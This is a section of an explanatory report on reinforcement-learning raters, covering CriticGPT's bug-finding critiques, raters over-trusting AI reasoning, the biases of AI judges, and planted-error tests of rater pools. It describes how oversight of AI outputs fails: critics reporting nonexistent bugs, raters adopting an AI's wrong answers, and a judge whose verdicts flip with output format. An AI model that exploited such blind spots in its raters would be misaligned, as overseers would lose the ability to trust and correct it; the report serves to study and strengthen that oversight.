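A developer can also keep its raters and help them notice more problems. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out problems in an answer. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded what they had done, and then rated several critiques of the altered code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic.

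CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know particular programming libraries. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone.

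CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real problem, but they also contained more false or trivial complaints. Contractors using CriticGPT made fewer such complaints than CriticGPT did alone, but more than contractors working without it.

The same project provides unusually direct evidence of a blind spot in a working rater pool. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to another contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% figure covers only answers in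 which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted unfounded critiques, but at least some of the difference probably came from errors that the first contractor had missed.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings to see if it made fewer mistakes. They acknowledged that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own.

Later experiments examined when raters trust an assistant too much. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help on the sentences where their AI had low confidence. Showing only search results and quotations from websites worked best. It raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't reduce it where the verdict was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it).

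When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were correct about 86% of the time in cases where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters in cases where it was wrong. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided this harm but brought no benefit.

Replacing the unaided majority verdicts with those of raters who had seen the evidence raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The gain came entirely from the 280 sentences that people checked. The AI's confident mistakes remained and now made up about three quarters of all errors.

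As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence then no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. A developer who tested an assistant only once, with new raters, would not have found this.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that the benefit of assistance depends on whether the AI is right. One form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, a gain that could have been due to chance. These results cover 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered incorrectly. Participants who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than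 half the time.

### AI judges and written rubrics

AI can also replace the raters altogether. This may be an improvement on checkable facts, since Jain and colleagues' AI was more accurate than the crowd's majority. But if a developer uses one AI judge for every comparison, that judge's blind spots affect the whole dataset.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, it did so in 73.8% of comparisons that divided raters and 73.1% of those with a clear human preference. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and replies that asked the user to clarify 6.9. A policy trained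 on these verdicts would learn to guess what users mean instead of asking.

Details that should be irrelevant can also change an AI judge's verdict. Jha had one judge label 500 comparisons twice, changing only the format in which it reported its choice. The two labels matched 47.2% of the time. The judge's preference moved from the first answer to the second in 146 comparisons and from the second to the first in three. A developer who ran the judge repeatedly in one format would get consistent results and not learn that another format would have reversed many of them. Jha's judges also agreed more with crowd raters than with experts.

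An AI judge can apply an expert's rubric, as a human grader can, but it may fail to notice that an answer doesn't meet a requirement. In the earlier example, one expert in ten would think to require a warning about a drug interaction. If one expert writes each rubric, a judge that notices 90% of missing warnings when the rubric requires them would catch only 9% of all missing warnings. Having ten experts contribute to each rubric would raise the figure to 59%.

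Wang and colleagues point out that rubric-based judges also need long, costly reasoning and still give a single verdict. That verdict doesn't show whether experts would disagree about the answer.

### Testing a pool with planted errors

Each of these designs depends on how often particular raters notice a particular kind of error, which the developer usually doesn't know. The most direct way to find out is to plant such errors in otherwise ordinary answers and count how many the raters catch.

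If raters catch all 60 planted errors of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that their true miss rate is below 5%, because raters with a 5% miss rate would catch all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If they miss one of the 60, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%. The developer would need 93 planted errors with no more than one miss to bring the limit back below 5%.

The result of a planted-error test applies only to the kind of error planted. Raters who catch 60 wrong dosages may still miss dangerous drug interactions, and a test in English is weak evidence about the raters who read Bengali. At 60 planted errors per test, covering ten kinds of error in five languages would take 3,000, even if the raters caught every one.

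The calculation also assumes that the 60 judgments are independent. If one person makes all of them, the result measures that person rather than the pool. If the items are all versions of the same wrong dosage, the result mostly measures whether raters know one fact.

The test should also include sound answers, to measure false alarms. Raters shouldn't be able to tell which tasks are tests, or they may check those more carefully than usual.

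Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes. McAleese and colleagues' contractors were supposed to plant only bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. These bugs were harder to find and more serious, on average, than the natural errors in the study. But a rater had already caught those natural errors, so they were probably easier to find than the errors still hidden in the data. A developer could make the test more realistic by having specialists collect mistakes from the current policy's answers, though this would leave out any mistakes that the specialists miss.

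A short version of the test could protect good raters from the filters described above. Suppose a rater who disagrees with most colleagues gets ten answers, each with a planted error. Someone who notices 80% of these errors will catch at least five more than 99% of the time, while someone who notices 10% will do so less than 1% of the time. The developer could run this test before removing anyone for low agreement, and give more of the relevant work to those who pass.
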